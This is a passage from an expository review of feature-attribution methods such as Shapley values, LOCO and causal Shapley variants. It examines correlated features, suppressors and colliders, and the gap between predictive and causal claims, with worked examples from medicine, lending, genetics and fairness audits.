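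The disagreements over single molecules are easier to interpret. Integrated Gradients gave the protein beta-catenin a high score because the model's predicted probability changed sharply with it. The knockoff method, which compares each feature with an artificial counterpart that carries no additional information about the outcome, found no evidence that beta-catenin adds information about the tumour type beyond the other features. One microRNA had a low Integrated Gradients score, but the knockoff method did find evidence for it. Both methods could be right, since Integrated Gradients describes the model's function and the knockoff method tests the conditional null. A laboratory choosing what to study next would have to decide which of these it cares about. The correct answers for the tumours weren't known, so the comparison can't show which method was more accurate.

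### Whether Shapley averages solve the correlation problem

Many people use Shapley values because correlated features make simpler measures hard to interpret. Verdinelli and Wasserman, in *Feature Importance* (2023), doubt that Shapley values help. In their view, LOCO is simpler and requires far less computation, and Shapley values "have little to offer beyond LOCO". They also propose a modification of Shapley values to deal with correlation.

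Two populations with a correlation of 0.99 show both what they object to and why others defend the Shapley average:

| Population | LOCO: x1, x2 | Shapley average: x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Y = 2X1 + noise | 0.08, 0 | 2.04, 1.96 |
| Y = X1 + X2 + noise | 0.02, 0.02 | 1.99, 1.99 |

The Shapley averages are nearly the same whether the outcome depends on one feature or on both. They divide the credit between the features without showing which ones the outcome depends on. The LOCO values do distinguish the two cases, because one of them is exactly 0 when the outcome depends on only one feature, but an analyst would need a great deal of data to detect the difference.

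The defence is that LOCO gives both features values near 0 in the second population, even though together they explain 3.98 units of variance. Williamson and Feng make this point about collinear features, where one determines the other. Leave-one-out measures give both 0 even if each is a good predictor by itself, while SPVIM gives both the same positive value. A hospital that stopped recording every measurement with a LOCO value near 0 could lose all its ability to predict the outcome.

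*Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) adds that LOCO values violate efficiency and symmetry when features are dependent. The claim about efficiency is correct, since the LOCO values in the second population add up to 0.04, not 3.98. Independence would not guarantee efficiency either, because each coin in the earlier example has a LOCO value equal to the whole explained variance, and the two add up to twice the total. The claim about symmetry is wrong for exact LOCO values if symmetry means Shapley's axiom. Two features that add the same amount to every set also add the same amount to the set of all the others, so they get the same LOCO value.

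How much the loss of efficiency matters depends on whether anyone needs shares that add up. The hospital only needs to know what it would lose by dropping both measurements. It can find out by training one model without either of them, rather than computing a Shapley average. In the second population, the mean squared error would rise by 3.98.

So Verdinelli and Wasserman are right on the central point that averaging over orders does not separate correlated features. But with 300 features, an analyst cannot try removing every group and has to know which ones to try. A feature with a large Shapley average and a LOCO value near 0, like either feature in the second population, must have substitutes among the others. The analyst can then look for those substitutes and remove them along with the feature.

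## Whether scores say anything about cause and effect

A hospital that stops recording blood pressure will predict deaths less accurately. But a doctor can't infer from this what would happen if she lowered a patient's blood pressure, which is a question about cause and effect. People often mistake a large attribution score for an answer to that question, and calling marginal Shapley values "interventional" makes the mistake more likely.

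Calling a score "causal" can mean two things. One is that changing a model's input changes its output, which is the kind of intervention Janzing and colleagues had in mind. If $f(x) = 2x_1$, raising the input $x_1$ by one unit raises the output by 2. The other is that changing the feature in the world changes the outcome $Y$. Even if the model predicts $Y$ perfectly, whether raising a patient's actual $X_1$ by one unit raises $Y$ by 2 depends on what causes what.

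### One distribution, three causal structures

In population A, where $Y = 2X_1$ plus noise and the features have a correlation of 0.8, the fitted model $f(x) = 2x_1$ is exactly right. Let the three variables be jointly normal and the noise have variance 1. At least three different processes could have produced this population:

1. $X_2$ causes $X_1$, which causes $Y$. Here $X_1$ is $0.8X_2$ plus noise, and $Y$ is $2X_1$ plus noise.
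2. $X_1$ causes both $X_2$ and $Y$. Here $X_2$ is $0.8X_1$ plus noise, and $Y$ is $2X_1$ plus noise.
3. $Y$ causes $X_1$, which causes $X_2$. Here $X_1$ is $0.4Y$ plus noise of variance 0.2, and $X_2$ is $0.8X_1$ plus noise.

The third structure is common in medicine. An infection causes a fever, so temperature is a good predictor of infection, but lowering it doesn't cure the infection.

All three processes generate the same joint distribution of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Y$, but interventions affect them differently. Each cell shows the effect of raising $x_1$ by one unit, followed by the effect of raising $x_2$ by one unit.

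| What changes | X2 → X1 → Y | X2 ← X1 → Y | Y → X1 → X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output, after editing one entry | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Outcome, after changing one feature in the world | 2, 1.6 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |

A score calculated from the joint distribution must be the same in all three columns, so it can't match the second row in more than one of them. Marginal and conditional Shapley values, LOCO and SPVIM are all scores of this kind. More data or a better model would not help, because $f$ is already perfect.

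Buijsman's *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* describes the same limit on programs that try to learn causes from data. Programs that test which variables are independent of which can at best narrow the possibilities to a *Markov equivalence class*, a set of causal structures that imply the same independences. These three structures form such a class, since in each $X_2$ and $Y$ are independent among cases with the same $X_1$.

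Stronger assumptions can sometimes settle the direction, such as that the relationships are linear, there are no hidden common causes and the noise is *not* normal. Under these assumptions, if we regress an effect on its cause, the residual is independent of the cause, but if we regress the cause on the effect, the residual is uncorrelated with the effect yet still depends on it. With normal noise, the residual is independent in both regressions because uncorrelated then implies independent, so this test can't identify the direction. Experiments still could. Assigning $X_2$ at random would separate the first structure from the other two, and assigning $X_1$ at random would separate the third from the other two.

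### Suppressors and colliders

In all three structures, $X_2$ is at least associated with the outcome, but a feature can get a large score even without such an association. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also depends on age, so a model has to adjust the reading for the patient's age.

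For example, suppose the severity of the disease $Y$ and age $X_2$ are independent standard normal variables, and blood pressure is $X_1 = Y + X_2$. The function $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ then recovers $Y$ exactly. At $(1, 1)$ the prediction is 0, because age accounts for all of the raised blood pressure. The marginal scores are $(1, -1)$ and the conditional scores are $(0.25, -0.25)$. In both cases the scores for age and blood pressure are equal in magnitude, though age has no effect on the disease and, on its own, gives no information about it.

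A feature like age, which improves predictions only by removing irrelevant variation from another feature, is a *suppressor variable*. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows analytically that, in a two-feature classification problem, gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance and both kinds of Shapley value all give the suppressor a nonzero score. Ranking the features does not solve the problem, because the suppressor's weight in the best linear model can be more than twice that of the informative feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found many of the same failures in simulations, but it acknowledges that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors affect explanations in practice.

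Causal diagrams show where the association comes from. Blood pressure is a *collider*, a variable with arrows pointing to it from two others, here disease and age. Age and disease are independent in the whole population, but not among people with the same blood pressure. If two people have the same high reading, the older one is less likely to be ill, because age already explains the reading. Statisticians call this kind of association *collider bias*.

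The example also shows why it is unclear what it means for a model to "use" a feature. Editing only the entry for age changes the prediction $x_1 - x_2$, but when a person actually ages, their blood pressure rises too and the prediction stays the same. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model might similarly put weight on a protected attribute to remove its influence from the other features. An auditor who treated the nonzero score as proof of discrimination would then conclude the opposite of what is true.

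Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement, the *statistical association property*, under which a method may give importance to a feature only if that feature is associated with the outcome. They consider this necessary for checking models, for scientific discovery and for choosing what to change. It is a reasonable safeguard against suppressors, but it excludes too much. In the earlier example of two coins, neither coin alone is associated with the outcome, so a method with this property must score both at 0, even though turning over either coin always changes the outcome. Haufe and colleagues mention diseases that arise from complex interactions between genes as something researchers hope to discover with these methods. In the extreme case, where each gene matters only in combination with the others, a method that met their requirement would have to score every one of these genes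 at 0, so researchers could not use it to discover the interaction.

Some methods do give suppressors a score of 0. The simplest is the covariance between a feature and the model's output, which is 0 for age and 1 for blood pressure in the example. Wilming and colleagues also report a 0 for Shapley values based on $R^2$, but that result depends on using a shortcut instead of refitting the model to each set of features. With refitting, age explains none of the variance alone and an additional half when added after blood pressure, so its score is the average, 0.25. The covariance has the opposite weakness, since it is 0 for both coins.

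### Setting the context instead of observing it

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, try to consider several features together without letting colliders distort the result. Their main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simulation, the glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise},$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate eaten and $Y$ is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for everyone else. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. But among patients with a reading of 135, the probability of diabetes is 98% if $C$ is 40, 66% if it is 60 and 7% if it is 80. Shapley values calculated from average outcomes therefore give a large breakfast a negative score, as if it protected against diabetes.

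Martin and Haufe call this association spurious, which is right if we read the score as a causal claim. But the score is correct as a claim about information, because a doctor who sees a reading of 135 and then hears that the patient ate a large breakfast should lower her estimate.

Their remedy is to treat the feature being scored differently from the others, which they call its context. They observe the feature but set the context:

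$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = E[Y \mid X_j, do(X_S)] - E[Y \mid do(X_S)].$$

The cc-Shapley value ("cc" stands for causal context) averages this difference over all sets $S$ of other features, with the usual Shapley weights. If someone sets the glucose level by hand, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing about breakfast gives no information about diabetes, and breakfast scores 0. Glucose's score still reflects that the reading is more informative once we know what the patient ate. This is because nothing causes $C$ in this example, so setting it has the same effect as observing it.

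Under their theorem, a feature scores 0 if every path between it and the outcome in the causal diagram is blocked. When no variables are observed, a path is blocked if it contains a collider. Observing the collider can open the path, but setting its value by intervention can't, because that removes the arrows pointing into it.

The theorem is about paths in the diagram, not associations in the data, so it doesn't force a score of 0 on the two coins. Each coin has an arrow leading straight to the outcome, and each gets credit once the other is set. (Martin and Haufe make this point with a different example, $Y = X_1X_2$ for two independent features that are 0 or 1 with equal probability. They say that neither feature is informative alone, which is a mistake, because $X_1 = 0$ guarantees that $Y = 0$.)

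Because cc-Shapley values give up the equal treatment of features, they no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. In the example with age and blood pressure, the prediction at $(1, 1)$ equals the average, but the values are 0.25 for blood pressure and 0 for age. The method also requires a causal diagram with no hidden common causes, and two fitted models for each feature and each set.

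Martin and Haufe tested cc-Shapley on three kinds of data. In a second diabetes simulation, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and both the index and diabetes raise two blood measurements. Ordinary Shapley values were negative for a high index because the blood measurements are colliders, while cc-Shapley values were positive. Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear systems, each with eight features and non-normal noise, which let an algorithm infer the causal diagrams from the data. When a second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it often changed the first feature's coefficient a great deal, but setting its value made almost no difference.

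The real data are measurements of proteins in cells, from a 2005 study that also supplied a causal diagram. Martin and Haufe used eight of the proteins and predicted the level of one, PKA, from the other seven. High levels of the protein P38 were associated with high levels of PKA when P38 was considered alone, but they often got negative Shapley values. The cc-Shapley values agreed better with each protein's own association with PKA. This is weak evidence that the corrected scores are true of cells. Martin and Haufe fitted a causal model along the arrows of the published diagram and calculated both kinds of score from samples of that model, so the comparison assumes the diagram is correct. Comparing the scores with results from the original study's experiments, in which researchers manipulated individual proteins, would have been a harder test.

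Even with the right diagram, a cc-Shapley value does not measure the effect of changing a feature. In the breakfast example, glucose scores highly although it is a symptom of diabetes, not a cause. Martin and Haufe intend this. They considered setting every feature, including the one being scored, but rejected the idea because glucose and breakfast would then both get zero importance. Zeros would be useless for diagnosing diabetes, but they would be the correct scores for a doctor who wants to know whether changing either one would affect the disease.

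### Asymmetric and causal Shapley values

Other researchers have built causal knowledge into scores for the model's prediction. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), by Christopher Frye, Ilya Feige and Colin Rowat, drops the symmetry axiom and gives some orders of arrival more weight than others. To favour root causes, the analyst uses only orders in which known causes come before their effects, and uses the conditional version to fill in absent features.

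In the first structure, $x_2$ comes first and adds 1.6, then $x_1$ adds 0.4. The analyst doesn't need a full diagram. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that someone who knows only that one feature is a cause of the others can put it first and average over all orders of the rest.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change the value function instead:

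$$v(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big].$$

This looks like the formula that leads to marginal scores, but here the intervention is on the features in the world, so it also changes whatever those features cause. In the first structure, setting $X_2$ to 1 raises the average $X_1$ to 0.8 and the average prediction to 1.6. In the other two structures, it changes neither average.

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees, and their model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal scores for the two days were similar, with almost all the credit going to temperature. With causal scores, some credit also went to the season, which distinguished a cool day for October from a warm one for December. Heskes and colleagues prefer causal scores because, they argue, people naturally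 explain an event by comparing it with what is normal in the circumstances. They say that user studies still have to confirm this.

The next table shows the results of applying all these methods to population A at $(1, 1)$. The last row uses the value function $E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, which Martin and Haufe rejected.

| Score at (1, 1) | X2 → X1 → Y | X2 ← X1 → Y | Y → X1 → X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
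| Marginal | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Conditional | (1.2, 0.8) | (1.2, 0.8) | (1.2, 0.8) |
| Asymmetric, causes first | (0.4, 1.6) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Causal (Heskes and colleagues) | (1.2, 0.8) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| cc-Shapley | (1.2, 0.8) | (2, 0.8) | (2, 0.8) |
| Shapley, setting features and averaging Y | (1.2, 0.8) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |

Only the last row distinguishes all three structures. Asymmetric and causal Shapley values can't distinguish the second from the third because they describe effects on the prediction rather than the outcome. In the third structure, raising $X_1$ in the world raises the prediction by 2 but leaves the outcome unchanged. Heskes and colleagues write at one point that each score estimates a feature's total effect "on the target", but this is true only if an intervention changes the outcome as much as it changes the prediction.

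No row matches the true effects in the first structure, which are 2 and 1.6. These add up to 3.6, because the effect of $X_2$ passes through $X_1$ and so is counted twice. The prediction is only 2 above the average, and scores that satisfy efficiency must add up to that difference, so they must understate at least one of the effects.

The two methods also require different causal knowledge. In *shapr* (2025), a software package that calculates both, the user must supply a partial causal order, in which features of unknown order form a group. For causal Shapley values, the user must also say whether the features in each group are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are in one group, for example, the causal scores at $(1, 1)$ are $(2, 0)$ with a common cause and $(1.2, 0.8)$ with mutual influence. Asymmetric values are $(1.2,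 0.8)$ either way, but they can change when the analyst adds a causal arrow that has no effect. Heskes and colleagues show this with a model that predicts the two-coin outcome exactly. When the output is 1, each coin scores 1/4, but if the analyst declares that the first coin precedes the second, the scores become 0 and 1/2.

Calculating these scores adds to the knowledge that went into them, since a causal order contains no numbers. But the most useful number comes before the averaging. An analyst who knows that $X_2$ causes $X_1$ can report that setting $X_2$ to 1 raises the average prediction by 1.6. Averaging turns this into a score of 0.8, which makes the shares add up but no longer describes any single intervention.

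### When a marginal calculation gives a real effect

Ordinary marginal values can describe causal effects in the world under certain conditions. Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie set these out in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*. They noticed that a *partial dependence plot*, a popular picture of how a model's average output varies with one feature, uses the same formula that Pearl derived for estimating causal effects. In the notation used here, the plot shows $v_{\text{marg}}(\{j\})$ at each value of feature $j$. If the model equals the population regression function $m$, and the other features $X_{-j}$ satisfy Pearl's *back-door criterion*, then

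$$E[Y \mid do(X_j = x_j)] = E\big[m(x_j, X_{-j})\big].$$

*Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* states the criterion as two conditions on the features that the analyst averages over. They must not include anything that $X_j$ causes, directly or indirectly, and they must block every path between $X_j$ and $Y$ that starts with an arrow into $X_j$. Such paths create associations that are not effects of $X_j$, for example through a common cause.

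In population A, the calculation gives an effect of 2 for each unit of $X_1$ and 0 for each unit of $X_2$. For $X_1$, the criterion holds in the first structure, where the true effect is 2. It fails in the third because no other feature can block the arrow from $Y$ to $X_1$. It also fails in the second, because $X_2$ is a consequence of $X_1$, but the true effect there is still 2, since the criterion is sufficient but not necessary. For $X_2$, the criterion holds in the second and third structures, where the true effect is 0, and fails in the first, because $X_1$ is a consequence of $X_2$. A table of scores for one model may therefore mix causal effects with numbers that are not causal effects, so the analyst has to check the criterion separately for each feature.

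An analyst can choose to average over only some of the model's features. *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* uses the causal diagram to choose which features to adjust for before making the plot. In the breakfast example, an analyst estimating the effect of breakfast on diabetes should leave glucose out, because averaging over glucose readings in the full model would again make breakfast look protective.

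A causal diagram shows which variables affect which, but not how large an effect is or whether it levels off beyond a certain dose. When the conditions hold, $v_{\text{marg}}(\{j\})$, which is calculated from the model and the data, shows both. The Shapley value also averages in what feature $j$ adds after other features have been set. The two agree, apart from a constant, when $m$ is a sum of functions of one feature each.

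### Models built for causal questions

Buijsman argues that machine learning can produce causal explanations, but usually not through a model trained only to predict. Like Watson and Floridi, he expects a causal explanation to show what would have happened if things had been different. Some models built for this purpose can help find the causal diagram, and others can estimate how strong each effect is.

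The first task is much less reliable. In one experiment that Buijsman describes, researchers ran a method based on neural networks 100 times on the same problem. It found one true arrow in 54 runs and reversed it in 35, and it included one false arrow in 95 runs. An arrow that appears in most runs may therefore still be false.

For the second task he recommends *double machine learning*. To estimate the effect of $X_1$ in population B, where $Y = 1.2X_1 + X_2$ plus noise, an analyst trains one model to predict $X_1$ from $X_2$ and another to predict $Y$ from $X_2$. She then regresses the second model's residuals on the first model's residuals. With perfect models the slope is 1.2. If the first model predicts $0.7x_2$ when the truth is $0.8x_2$, and the second predicts $1.86x_2$ when the truth is $1.96x_2$, the slope is still 1.195. Small errors in the models have little effect because they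 change the slope only through the product of the two errors and the square of the first.

This precision depends on the diagram, which the analyst has to supply. The slope of 1.2 is the full effect of $X_1$ if $X_2$ is a common cause of $X_1$ and $Y$. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$ instead, the data are the same, but raising $X_1$ by one unit also raises $X_2$ by 0.8, and the full effect is 2.

To show why ordinary predictive models are not enough, Buijsman cites one that predicted the risk of death for patients with pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care. He describes the level of care as a confounder that biases the estimated effect of asthma. But in his account the asthma leads to the extra care, so care is part of how asthma affects survival. Under that hospital's policy, having asthma may have lowered the risk of dying.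 It would still be a mistake to use the model to decide that patients with asthma don't need intensive care, because the prediction depends on their receiving it.

Buijsman also sees promise in techniques that extract a small causal diagram from a trained network and check it by intervening on the network. A diagram extracted from the pneumonia model would still have an arrow from asthma to a lower risk of death, since that is what the model learned. He therefore treats such diagrams as candidate explanations, which scientists would have to test by intervening in the world.

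## What practitioners may conclude under each reading

Most papers that publish attribution scores include a chart that ranks the features, but few include a causal diagram or an experiment. How the authors describe the chart determines which claim they make, and their wording often fits several claims at once.

### How researchers report the scores

In *CLE-SH*, Kim, Lee and Seo (2024) collected the papers listed on PubMed, a database of medical research, in one week of April 2024 that had both SHAP and machine learning in the title or abstract. Of the 33 they could read, 28 showed a summary plot, which ranks the features and displays each one's local scores. Only six included what they called a dependence plot, which shows how a feature's score changes with its value. Most papers that left some features off the summary plot showed 10, 15 or 20 features without giving a reason.

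*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found 64 studies that reported some method of explanation, most often SHAP. These studies usually gave one ranking of features for all patients, and few connected the ranking to a treatment decision.

Some researchers also use the scores to learn how the world works. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) found 1,151 scientific articles that mention explainability. Of these, 56 (4.9%) used it to form new hypotheses, 39 of them with SHAP. The paper calls this share a lower bound because the language models that screened the abstracts may have missed some articles that did so.

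None of these reviews counts how often authors describe a high score as a cause. The closest evidence comes from ordinary statistical studies. Romo, Barcellini and colleagues (2025), in *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature*, examined 40 studies of patients with drug-resistant tuberculosis and judged that 32 (80%) mixed up prediction and causation. In 27 studies the statistical approach was purely predictive, but only two kept to prediction in the discussion. Of the 30 with a predictive question or approach, 15 interpreted predictors as causes, and 14 of those also proposed interventions to change them.

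*Prediction or causality?*, an earlier review of leading journals in six medical fields, found such mixing in 46 of 180 studies (26%). The gap between 26% and 80% may reflect the tuberculosis review's narrow topic as well as the journals each review covered. Neither rate can substitute for the missing count of SHAP papers, but a ranked list of predictors makes the same mistake easy whether it comes from a regression or from SHAP.

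### Three papers, sentence by sentence

*Machine learning for prediction of Helicobacter pylori infection* first describes SHAP, in its methods section, as evaluating each feature's contribution to the prediction, which is a correct claim about the model. It then describes SHAP as showing whether a predictor's influence "on the target variable is positive or negative". The target variable is infection with the stomach bacterium, so this is a claim about patients rather than $f$. The paper concludes that researchers can therefore determine whether a feature "acts as a protective factor or a risk factor", but the passage gives no evidence about infection to support moving from the model to patients.

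The same steps give a wrong answer in the earlier example, where age helps a model interpret blood pressure. That model was $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$, so a higher age $x_2$ lowers the prediction. Anyone who followed these steps would conclude that age protects against the disease, even though the two are unrelated.

*Machine learning identifies immune-perinatal predictors of infantile hemangioma*, about a benign tumour in babies, also begins by describing contributions to predictions, but a few lines later it says the plot "identified dominant risk factors". Romo and colleagues call the term "risk factor" ambiguous because it can mean a predictor or a cause. A reader who doesn't know which meaning applies can't tell what evidence to ask for.

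*Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition* is more careful about computation. It repeated the analysis with 20 random seeds, found an average rank correlation of 0.94 between runs, and reported that all the runs agreed on the "top seven drivers", which included overtime and being single. But the data are synthetic, so the agreement shows that the networks respond to the benchmark in similar ways and doesn't explain why real nurses resign. The paper also describes each network both as reinitialised and as trained onward from a saved checkpoint. If the networks started from the checkpoint, they shared most of their training, which would make their agreement less impressive.

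Other papers separate claims about the model from claims about the world. *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer* explains that its SHAP values are on the log-odds scale, describe the model rather than the biology, and, unlike regression coefficients, are not adjusted associations. In *Antibiotic-associated adverse events in bone and joint infections*, five of the top 20 features described the report itself, such as its year and whether a physician filed it. These features can help predict which reports describe a severe outcome, but the paper warns against treating them as causes.

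A paper can warn against reading attribution scores causally and still contain passages that encourage that reading. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a paper on fertility treatment, cautions that high scores do not show that changing a feature would change the chance of a live birth. It then recommends that clinicians base counselling on "a quantified, feature-level risk explanation". A patient who hears how much her age contributes to her risk will probably take this as a statement about her body, not about the model. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome* puts its warning that SHAP does not infer causality under a heading that describes the section as causal inference analysis.

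### One high score, five sentences

Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict which patients will die within 30 days of admission. Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, has the highest mean absolute SHAP value, 0.42 on the log-odds scale. A positive contribution of that size would raise a predicted risk from 10% to about 14%, or from 50% to about 60%. The hospital may draw a different conclusion about creatinine under each reading, and each conclusion requires its own evidence.

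| Reading and sentence | Function scored | How to leave creatinine out | Extra evidence needed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the function: "Creatinine has the highest mean absolute marginal SHAP value, 0.42." | Fitted model | Fill it in from other patients' records | An exact calculation, or a range for the sampling error | An exact recalculation with the same settings that gives a different value or ranking |
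| Use by the model: "Changing the creatinine entry alone can change the predicted risk." | Fitted model | Overwrite the entry | None, if the exact marginal score is not 0 | The same output for every value of the entry, whatever the other entries are |
| Predictive value in the population: "Creatinine by itself helps to predict death among such patients." | Best predictor that uses creatinine alone | Predict the overall death rate for everyone | Outcomes of new patients | The same death rate at every creatinine level |
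| Association given the other features: "Among patients who are alike on all other recorded features, the death rate varies with creatinine." | Population regression function | Retrain without it | Outcomes of new patients, and good models with and without creatinine | No loss of accuracy when the best possible model does without it |
| Cause: "Lowering a patient's creatinine would lower the risk of death." | Average outcome after an intervention | Set the level in the patient | A trial, or a justified causal diagram with suitable data | A trial in which lowering creatinine alone does not reduce deaths |

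Creatinine ranks highest only in the first sentence. To rank features by how much they add to prediction, a hospital has to estimate that amount for every feature, and the order may change.

Whether the fourth sentence is true depends on what else the hospital records. Many hospitals also record an estimate of kidney function, which they calculate from creatinine, age and sex. If the list includes that estimate along with age and sex, then patients who match on all the features other than creatinine also have the same creatinine, apart from rounding. Creatinine then can't add anything, so the fourth sentence is false. Taking the estimate off the list could make it true without any change in the patients.

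The fifth sentence is probably false, because a high creatinine level is mainly a sign that the kidneys are failing, and removing creatinine from the blood would not repair them. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes* similarly warns, about a different treatment, that influential predictors may be markers of disease severity. Treating kidney failure could still prevent deaths, but that is a causal claim about a different intervention and needs its own trial.

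### Why the sentences do not form a scale

A later sentence in this series can be true when an earlier one is false. The sentences are therefore not ordered from weak claims to strong ones, and a cautious author cannot always make a claim safer by changing "causes" to "is associated with".

Suppose doctors give a drug to the sicker half of their patients, and 20% of that half die. Without the drug, 30% would have died. Of the healthier half, who don't get the drug, 20% also die. The drug prevents deaths, yet the death rate is the same in both groups. So "the drug lowers the risk of death" is true, and "the drug is associated with a lower risk of death" is false, even though it sounds more cautious.

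In other pairs of sentences, too, one can be true and the other false. When $X_2$ affects the outcome only through $X_1$, it is a cause but adds no information once we know $X_1$. In the blood pressure example, age predicts nothing by itself but helps predict the outcome when we also know blood pressure. A model can also use a feature that has no connection with the outcome, because it has learned from chance patterns in the training data.

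The analyst needs recorded outcomes or an experiment to move from a sentence about the model to any of the sentences about patients. Adding "may" or "potentially" weakens a claim but does not change which evidence would support it.

### Telling an applicant why the bank refused credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has long entitled refused applicants to specific reasons. The detailed regulations can change, and other countries have their own rules, so a lender has to check what currently applies where it operates. Whatever the law requires, a reason for a refusal is a claim about how the lender made its decision, not about who repays loans.

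Global scores can't explain a model's decision about one applicant, because a feature that matters for most applicants may not have mattered for that one. Conditional scores are risky because they can be nonzero for a feature the model never used. Marginal scores for the individual application are more suitable, but they depend on which other applicants are used for comparison.

Suppose a model awards points for income and credit history and approves anyone with at least 50 in total. The refused applicant has 10 points for income and 20 for history.

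| | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant's points | 10 | 20 |
| Average points of all applicants | 30 | 32 |
| Average points of applicants who just passed | 15 | 35 |
| Marginal score, compared with all applicants | −20 | −12 |
| Marginal score, compared with those who just passed | −5 | −15 |

Income is the main reason in the first comparison and credit history in the second, and both sets of scores are correct. The second comparison is closer to what the applicant probably wants to know, which is how they differ from people who got the loan. If income can earn at most 40 points and history at most 38, the lender can add that a better credit history alone would not have been enough, since it would have raised the total to 48 at most. A higher income alone could have raised it to 60. The lender learns this by running the model on changed applications, not from the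 scores.

The lender also has to check that the model made the decision. If a separate rule rejects everyone who has had an account for less than a year, the scores for income and history are irrelevant to an applicant rejected under that rule.

None of this justifies the causal claim that a better credit history would make the applicant more likely to repay. The lender would need evidence about borrowers to support that claim.

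### Choosing genes for an experiment

A biologist who wants a diagnostic test only needs genes that help predict how patients respond to a drug, whether or not those genes influence the response. She can look for them by estimating what each gene contributes to prediction in new patients. If she wants a target for a new drug, she needs a cause, and attribution scores can only help her choose which genes to test.

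*Disc inflammation and intercellular communication in shaping the immune microenvironment*, a study of degenerating spinal discs, describes its SHAP analysis as offering "insights into potential biological mechanisms", which SHAP scores cannot provide by themselves. The study also used Mendelian randomization, which, unlike SHAP, is designed to estimate causal effects. This method treats inherited genetic variants as a natural experiment and relies on assumptions of its own, for instance that the variants affect the outcome only through the exposure under study.

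A laboratory experiment can also test the wrong claim. *Null importance* points out that disturbing a cell can change the activity of its genes whichever gene the experimenter targets. Suppose 60% of untouched leukaemia cells survive a drug, but only 45% survive after a biologist silences her chosen gene. If 47% survive when she silences an unrelated gene, only 2 points of the 15-point drop are specific to her choice. Comparing the silenced cells with untouched ones shows that silencing a gene affects survival, but not how much of the effect depends on which gene she silenced.

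She also has to decide which effect she wants to measure. *Null importance* distinguishes a gene's total effect on another gene from its direct effect, which excludes anything that passes through other genes. It says the direct effect is arguably more relevant to drug targets, which is doubtful, since a drug that works through several intermediate genes still works. The direct effect is also harder to measure. *Null importance* proposes comparing cells in which all the other genes have the same activity and claims that this rules out confounding. But the comparison can mislead if something unmeasured influences both an intermediate gene and the response. The intermediate gene is then a collider, and holding it fixed can create an association where there is no direct effect.

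### Checking reliance on a protected attribute

Suppose an employer predicts job performance $Y$, which has mean 0 and variance 1, from a test score $X_1$. Half of the applicants belong to a group whose members usually get coaching. Coaching adds one point to their scores but does not improve their performance. If $A$ is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, and $Y$ is independent of $A$, then $X_1 = Y + A$.

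The model $x_1 - a$ predicts performance perfectly by subtracting the benefit of the coaching. Its mean absolute marginal SHAP value for group membership is 0.5. An engineer who wants that score to be 0 can delete the entry and retrain. The best linear model is then $0.8(x_1 - 0.5)$.

*Null importance* shows that common definitions of fairness are different nulls for the protected attribute, and the two models satisfy opposite ones:

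| Requirement | x1 − a | 0.8(x1 − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the group entry alone never changes the prediction | Fails | Holds |
| Predictions are independent of group (demographic parity) | Holds | Fails, by 0.8 on average |
| Predictions are independent of group among people who perform equally well (equalized odds) | Holds | Fails, by 0.8 |
| Changing a person's group in the world would not change the prediction (counterfactual fairness) | Holds | Fails, if membership leads to coaching |

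Deleting the entry reduced its score to 0 but gave the coached group an advantage it did not have before. The employer may still have to delete it if the law forbids any use of the attribute. The employer can't tell from the score which requirement applies.

An auditor can check the first three requirements without any attribution scores. The auditor checks the first by changing the group entry and running the model again, the second by comparing the predictions for the two groups, and the third by making the same comparison among people with equal recorded performance. Checking the fourth requires causal knowledge.

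If the auditor finds a gap between the groups, scores can help locate its source. *Null importance* also offers a test for proxies, which flags a feature if it carries information about the protected attribute that the other features don't. This test misses duplicates. If a postcode and a district code carry the same information about a person's ethnic group, neither adds anything to the other, so both pass.

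### What reporting rules would prevent

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for anyone who reports additive attribution scores. It asks for:

1. the model and the output that the scores explain
2. what counts as a feature, and how the scores are displayed
3. the reference records or baseline
4. the value function
5. the path or sampling scheme
6. the axioms that the method satisfies
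7. the size of the computation and the uncertainty
8. the result of a randomization check
9. a measure of faithfulness or stability
10. the known ways in which the method can fail in this setting

Readers would then know whether a score is in log odds or probabilities, would not accidentally compare marginal scores with conditional ones, and could tell how much a ranking might change in another run.

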